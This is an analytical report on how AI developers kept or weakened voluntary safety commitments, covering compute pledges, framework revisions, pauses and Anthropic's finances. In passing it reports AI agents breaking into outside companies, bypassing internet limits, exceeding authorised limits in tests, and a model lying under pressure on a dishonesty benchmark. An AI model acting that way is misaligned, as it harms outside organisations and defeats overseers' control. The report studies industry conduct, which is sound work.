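In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

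This is one of the few voluntary commitments with a number in it, but its terms were loose. OpenAI did not say whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it. The company said it was integrating the work more closely into the rest of its research. Its chief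 executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety.

OpenAI had disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power, so arguing that three of the four years were still to come would be a weak defence. It has also not published the figures outsiders would need to believe any claim that other safety researchers had used the promised share.

### Permission to follow a rival down

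In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the new version, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's.

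OpenAI argues that strict safeguards on its own model achieve little when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This makes some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already use a rival's system to design a weapon, OpenAI's refusal may only send the criminal there. It makes less sense for loss of control, since a second uncontrolled system is a new danger even if one already exists.

One of the index's reviewers considered the clause a retreat. Reviewers also objected that such clauses, which they saw as common to all the developers, reward a race to the bottom, since one reckless release could lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows that process, but a company could remain slightly more protective than its rivals as standards fall and still end up with far weaker safeguards than it started with.

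Whether a company has kept a commitment can also depend on how the commitment is interpreted, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's analysis for The Midas Project, argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the text unambiguous, but no independent body could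 settle the dispute.

### Late documents at Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In the 2023 White House pledges, Google had committed to report publicly on significant new models, and at the Seoul summit it had committed to be transparent about its safety work. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one near the end of that month.

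Google said that the first release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics answered that the public was already using the model. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The delay lasted only weeks, but those were the weeks when outside researchers could have warned users or asked Google to fix problems before most people had access.

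A similar disagreement arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out additional tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

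### xAI's lying threshold

xAI, the developer of Grok, brought a draft framework consisting largely of placeholders to the February 2025 deadline. It published a fuller version six months later, and this one contained something unusual, a clear numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it otherwise treats as false when somebody pressures it.

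One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher counters that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it only produces text. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just inside the limit.

Because xAI's policy set a numerical threshold, outsiders could see within days that the company's conduct did not match it, whereas disputes about OpenAI's and Google's frameworks are about what a phrase means. But the threshold alone did not stop the release. The index's reviewers noted that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to stop one, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

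### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's case matters most because its original promise was the strongest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from September 2023, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic narrowed that promise. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new text, under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

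From October 2024, a footnote to the old promise already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready and Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause | Delay as needed |
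| Safeguards are not ready and Anthropic has no significant lead, but no rival is behaving dangerously | Pause | No promise to delay |
| A rival has crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | No promise to delay without a significant lead |

The main change, shown in the middle row, is that a close rival now excuses Anthropic from pausing, even if that rival is careful. Previously, the rival had to be dangerous.

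This is close to the leader's behaviour in the 2013 race model, except that Anthropic promises safeguards and risk reports even when it has no lead.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In announcing the new policy, Anthropic also argued that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without government help.

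Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger could force a ruinous pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But such pressure might well lead a company to find fewer dangers.

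Anyone who designs safety rules should take this argument seriously. But the new policy has the same weakness in a different place. Anthropic must now judge whether it has a significant lead, and if it decides that it doesn't, it is no longer bound by its promise to delay. This judgement may at least be easier for outsiders to check. For example, they could notice if the company told investors that it was well ahead but told safety reviewers that it was not.

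#### The replies

A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The concern is that other companies could justify weak policies by pointing to the most cautious developer, the reverse of a race to the top. The timing weakens this charge, because OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. If one company did lead the others to weaken their policies, Anthropic's 2024 footnote is a more likely cause than its 2026 policy.

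Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the industry for creating the race it now offers as an excuse. He told Axios that companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the index's reviewers credited the company with generally positive engagement on policy.

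Anthropic's response to SB 53 has also drawn criticism. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary, and the law bound it only to vague ones. A lawyer might call this prudent, because ambitious binding promises would expose Anthropic to penalties that less ambitious rivals avoid, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of its size.

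The index's reviewers still rated Anthropic's framework the best of the nine after the change, citing its detailed thresholds, the outside reviews of its risk reports and a named officer responsible for the policy. So version 3.0 exposes Anthropic's reasoning to more outside scrutiny while committing the company to less. Anthropic may still pause without the promise, and both it and OpenAI did pause some work later in 2026. But rivals, customers and governments can no longer count on a pause in advance, which matters a great deal if the companies are playing an assurance game.

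### Promises kept or strengthened

Anthropic's old policy worked at least once. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It applied the stricter safeguards its policy reserved for such models, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. The safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked harmless requests, but Anthropic could still release the model.

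As promised, Anthropic has also published the standing instructions for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs its changes to them, although it leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. xAI made a similar promise in 2025, after unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led the chatbot to censor some political answers and, in a separate incident, to make racially charged statements. xAI published the instructions, but the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that xAI had not updated the published version since December.

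Other companies have widened their frameworks. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to the risks it covers. Meta added provisions on loss of control and promised to publish a specification of how its most advanced models should behave, and then results showing how well they comply. It had not published the specification when the institute collected its evidence. However, both companies were among the four whose pledges to pause had weakened.

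OpenAI has also begun to allow "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts it in *AI #197*. Their value will depend on what they may see and publish, and on whether OpenAI can remove them when they find something embarrassing.

Most of these improvements take staff time or computing power, or require a company to give up some secrecy. None would force it to let a rival get ahead, as the pledges that companies weakened would have.

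### Was competition the cause?

Executives and critics both tend to blame competition for broken promises, which is convenient for executives because it puts the fault on their rivals. Several other causes could produce the same policy change, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition | Internal papers weigh the promise against lost customers or time; the company restores the promise once rivals accept the same one |
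| Politics | The first drafts of the change follow a government threat or the failure of a law |
| Thresholds that nobody can measure | Test results were ambiguous; the company replaces the threshold but keeps the duty to stop |
| Changed beliefs about risk | Internal estimates of the danger fell before the policy changed |
| Fear of legal liability | The company moves detailed promises out of documents that a law makes binding |

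OpenAI's clause about rivals explicitly mentions competition, but it could come from either of two motives. OpenAI may fear losing business to a less careful company, or it may believe that its own caution is useless once a rival has released something equally dangerous. Polborn's first model, in which one reckless company sets the risk for everybody, supports that belief. If OpenAI used the clause, its choice of which safeguards to relax would help to tell the motives apart. A company worried mainly about the public would relax only the safeguards that the rival's release had made pointless, while one worried about sales would relax those that annoyed customers most.

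Competition is a likely but unproven cause of the Superalignment failure. Demand for ChatGPT was growing quickly and chips were scarce, so long-term safety research competed with product teams for them. But internal politics may also have played a part, because OpenAI's leadership was in turmoil. Sutskever had joined the board in dismissing Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. Records of the team's requests for chips could help show which cause mattered more. If the refusals began well before that November, the shortage is the better explanation. Internal politics looks more important if they began afterwards and other research teams kept their shares.

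If Google finished its safety tests before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing a summary would hardly have delayed the release. Competition would then explain little, and Google more likely gave the summary low priority or was reluctant to invite criticism. If Google instead chose to release the model before finishing the tests, that looks much more like racing its competitors.

Competition does not explain xAI's conduct well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced the same rivals and still published serious frameworks before xAI did. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which suggests that its management's priorities were the cause. Competition also fails to explain the general pattern in the White House study, where the six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the companies racing hardest.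 Those six may have had more staff to write documents and more journalists watching them, but other companies scored low without being in a close race.

Anthropic's change probably had more than one cause. Competition is the best explanation for the new exception, because Kaplan gave it as the reason and the wording refers directly to the company's lead. Ambiguous tests can explain why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds, but not why it weakened the duty to stop, because it could have treated every unclear result as dangerous, as it had with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic is unlikely to have lowered its estimate of the danger, since it still warns prominently of catastrophe. It may instead have changed its view on whether pausing alone would help.

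Politics is harder to separate from competition. Version 3.0 is unlikely to have been an attempt to please the government, because in the same week Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on military use. A more plausible political influence is the federal government's hostility to regulation. As long as Anthropic expected a law to bind its rivals too, it could think of its own pause pledge as temporary. Once that hope faded, keeping the pledge meant falling behind alone. If this explanation is right, Anthropic should restore an unconditional duty to pause if a law or an enforceable agreement imposes the same duty on its rivals, since competition would no longer be a good excuse for refusing.

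## When have AI companies accepted losses for safety?

AI companies gave up time or sales for safety several times in 2026. Anthropic probably made the biggest sacrifice when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for months, because no incident had forced it to. OpenAI's pauses came after its systems had broken into other people's computers or got past its controls. In every case, the company still had other models to sell and could reverse its decision without asking anyone.

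| Episode in 2026 | What did the company give up? | Did it follow an incident? | What could customers buy instead? | Did a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Up to four months of general sales | No | Older Claude models | Rivals had time to catch up, but Anthropic's sales more than doubled |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Yes | Existing GPT models | No visible gain |
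| OpenAI pauses more training (September) | An open-ended period of work on its best models | Yes | GPT-6 Astra | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A launch planned for October | It followed worrying internal tests | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Google launched four models soon afterwards |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Early sales to most customers | Possibly | Earlier Gemini models | Unclear |
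| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | At least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and others | Too early to tell |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a few partners, so that they could test and strengthen their defences against hacking. The public got access to a model of this class in June, once Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were ready. This account comes from an October reply to critics by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). He wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post.

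Four months probably overstates the sacrifice, because every developer spends some time testing a model between training and release. Anthropic's business also grew quickly in the meantime. Its sales were $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to 中财网's *Anthropic指数纳入即将生效 机构资金或驱动反弹* (2026). The nine-month total was $33.2 billion, so second-quarter sales were about $11.5 billion. Mythos might have pushed sales higher, but Anthropic could clearly afford to wait.

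Government orders caused other delays that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These delays also cost the companies money, but the companies were obeying the government, so the delays are weak evidence of what either would have done on its own.

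### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

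The second pause was broader. In September, after its agents had again got past limits on their internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. It set no end date, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

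After finding that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta's Muse model also broke into another company's systems, and Zuckerberg later said Meta had delayed a Muse release over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

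These pauses did take time away from development. But a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders also faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so stopping may be its cheapest option. A pause before anything has gone wrong is better evidence that a company puts safety first.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

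OpenAI gave up the launch of its best model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a larger concession than a short training pause. However, it still released GPT-6.1 Sol and kept selling GPT-6 Astra. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions on their own computers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and may have won customers whom GPT-6.1 Astra would have attracted.

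Google announced one Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Twelve days earlier, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because companies also restrict launches when they are short of chips or want to try a product on a few customers first. Argon is therefore the weakest example of a company accepting losses for safety.

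### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced several measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The best known is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

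Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling such decisions "costly delays". The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain, while the pause on releases depends on the classifiers. Some news reports, including Johnson's, treated the six weeks as a delay to a finished model's release.

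Anthropic could still sell its current Claude models, which the delay does not affect (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). According to Tech Trenches, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Either the pause on releases began later, or it doesn't cover updates to existing models.

#### The 14-day wait

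Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety work during that time. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement so that people have time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If Anthropic trained such a model every seven weeks, its capabilities researchers would have to go without the newest one for two weeks out of every seven. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the newest one's improvements over it. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which can be hard to separate from capabilities work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either.

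#### Staff and security

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Most of the first group came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The moves are a loss for Anthropic if those people would otherwise have improved the next model. They may also outlast the delay in the model's release, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first group moved indefinitely.

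Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work protects the public, but it also protects the company's most valuable property from competitors, so some of it would make commercial sense even if the public were not at risk.

Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic's managers can therefore end them at their own discretion.

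### How much of a lead is six weeks?

Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and they rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads an American rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over a Chinese rival.

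Six weeks also matters more than it used to. If METR is right that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago, the company can do in six weeks what would have taken about twelve weeks then.

But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during the six-week pretraining delay, and the delayed model may benefit from what they learn. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and favours a much longer pause.

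He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are uncertain, but the reasoning is sound, because a waiting period slows every new generation of models rather than causing a single delay at the start.

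### What might six weeks cost?

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the cost. A rough calculation can show what it depends on, using these assumptions:

- Without the new model, sales stay at their third-quarter level of about $1.3 billion a week.
- The new model reaches customers exactly six weeks late, and later models keep to their original schedule.
- The new model would have raised weekly sales by 5%, 20% or 50%.
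- Customers who leave during the wait take 0%, 2% or 10% of existing sales with them for a year.
- Anthropic uses the spare chips and staff productively, so neither sits idle.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without the new model's extra sales | $0.39 billion | $1.56 billion | $3.90 billion |
| Existing sales lost for a year | $0 | $1.35 billion | $6.76 billion |
| **Total lost sales** | **$0.4 billion** | **$2.9 billion** | **$10.7 billion** |

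The percentages are guesses. The results are lost sales, so the lost profit would be smaller. If Anthropic's sales double before the model is ready, every sales figure in the table doubles. If each later model also arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses six weeks of extra sales each time.

Losing customers accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost in the high estimate. A delay therefore costs much less when customers are happy with the current models or when rivals slow down too. Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale. It could cover even the high estimate, although it has far larger computing bills to pay over the coming years.

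### Why did the shares rise?

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares had other reasons to rise that day, so the gain is not clear evidence that investors reward caution.

The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes then have to buy the shares, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, and other investors often buy beforehand. The shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Nolan also reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed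 the rumours and some experts doubted them, but even false rumours can move a share price.

The essay added little to what investors could already have learned about the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to the pretraining of a new model.

Even without these complications, the expected cost is too small to detect in one day's share price. The middle estimate of $2.9 billion is about 0.2% of the roughly $1.5 trillion at which the share sale valued the company. The price moved far more than that in just over a week, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a close of $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies across several delays. So far, the evidence shows only that the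 announcement did not cause a mass sell-off.

### Marketing, protection or damage control?

Tech Trenches argues that the delay is marketing. It says Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It adds that the delay was described as a risk to investors in October and then as an example of leadership in November. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk.

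Amodei had answered a similar charge in October from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip team and other signs of a company trying to win the race. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including the Mythos delay, strict filtering of biology requests, the company's dispute with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, which Constantin (2026) also reports in *I take responsibility*. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the choices had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

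A company can sincerely make a sacrifice for safety and then advertise it. Amodei's race to the top depends on publicity, because rivals cannot copy a practice they haven't heard of. There will be better evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere in January. If it misses its own security targets and extends the delay while Google launches new models, it will be hard to explain the extra weeks as advertising.

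Other critics think Anthropic wants protection from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that incumbents can "close the club behind them" (Freedom Bunker's paraphrase) if only rich developers can afford to follow the rules. Amodei replies that his proposed law would exempt smaller companies, though a company trying to reach the frontier would eventually have to pay the costs of complying. The objection applies to the law but not to Anthropic's delay, since waiting alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

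The announcement could also be damage control. Claude had hacked three organisations, several safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared shortly before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The October filing partly supports him, because it shows that Anthropic chose to delay before the coalition's statement and the protest. But it made that choice after the summer's break-ins, which had already given every frontier developer a reason to look more careful.

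## Can a safety-first company succeed commercially?

Anthropic has accepted some losses for safety and still multiplied its sales. This does not prove safety caused the growth or that the company could afford much larger losses. Both questions matter to its founders, who wanted to change how rivals behave as well as build a business.

### The race-to-the-top argument

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had looked for a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and leaving it to authoritarian governments. It would show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially", and so make safety something on which AI companies compete. In his November sequel, which also announced the six-week delay, Amodei explained how one company's example could spread:

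1. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them.
2. Its responsible practices attract researchers. Amodei asks recruits who came because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice.
3. Customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on rivals.
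4. Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public to oversee the whole industry.

The recruiting step is the most persuasive because it works even on a rival that doesn't care about safety. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that keeps losing them falls behind. But Amodei refers to the practice only as "X" and doesn't name any company that changed its behaviour, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

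Amodei also admits that the strategy conflicts with itself. A leading company speeds up the field, but it also has more influence on other companies' safety practices. Anthropic therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to build the best model, and outsiders cannot tell which one it is acting on.

### The commercial results

The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, using figures and estimates from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

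| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of running Claude for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Share of revenue left after that cost | 12% | 85% |

Anthropic's customers now pay several times what it costs to serve them. Most of the company's computing budget goes to training, research and its own use of Claude.

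Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that was a change in "fair value", according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could exchange for shares, so the notes rose in value as the company did. Accountants record that rise as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company.

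Without the fair-value change, the loss was about $8.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still calls Anthropic profitable because its cash flow for the half-year was $3.9 billion. But cash flow and profit can differ widely, for instance when a company pays staff in shares or customers pay in advance, so "able to fund its current operations" would be a safer description.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Sales still grew fast in October, rising by $10 billion to an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of the month, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Anthropic had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025.

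Investors were also enthusiastic. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, and received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The rest went to existing shareholders who sold. Adding the $26 billion private placement and the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September brings its total to about $237 billion before fees and later spending, which is enough to afford a short delay.

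### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic's sales rose 14-fold in the year to mid-2026. Its reputation for safety dates from its founding in 2021 and has changed little, so it cannot explain much of that rise. Better products probably explain more, especially Claude Code, the programming agent that HeadTopics credits with much of the demand. Safety may still have been a condition of some sales. A bank, for example, might exclude suppliers it distrusts, then choose among the rest on performance and price.

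Customers want the newest models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The company's reputation applies to its older models too, so buyers who cared mainly about reputation would have had less reason to switch. But new models can also be more reliable, which is a kind of safety, and some customers may have switched for that reason.

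The third quarter provides only weak evidence on whether many businesses would change supplier over safety. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which should have won Anthropic customers if many businesses would switch. Mowshowitz instead judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, and he attributed this mainly to the quality of the two companies' models. However, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude at the end of July, so buyers may have seen no clearly safer choice. Anthropic also had too few chips to meet demand, which would have limited any gain.

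Judging by prices, any premium for safety seems small. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform. Developers apparently use cheap models for much of their work and pay more for Claude when they think it does a better job.

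Refusing a customer on ethical grounds has cost Anthropic business. It would not let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Some customers may have chosen Anthropic because it refused, but its total sales do not show how many.

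A survey of business buyers would help only if it separated different kinds of safety. Almost any buyer will agree that safety matters, but many will mean data security or fewer mistakes by that. It would be more useful to ask buyers whether they have ever rejected a cheaper or more capable model because its developer neglected the risks of biological weapons or loss of control. Records of lost bids would be better still, because a buyer can claim to value safety in a survey without giving anything up.

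Safety has probably helped Anthropic more through recruiting. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, had joined the company earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by The State of AI. He said the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. A reputation that attracts such people can help a company build better models, but they may leave and publicly say why when they stop believing it.

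### How success creates pressure

#### Computing contracts

Anthropic has committed to paying for computing power for many years, but press estimates of the total vary widely. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave more than twice as much. Anthropic had redacted the total from its October prospectus, which describes the company to investors before a share sale, so reporters added up different sets of contracts. The other figures below come from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, from MarketWatch and Reuters as relayed by International Business Times UK, and from a Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

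| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Future computing and infrastructure leases in the October prospectus |
| $518 billion | Reuters | At least a decade's spending in an earlier, confidential prospectus, about 80% of it unavoidable |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch | An estimate that includes potential spending |
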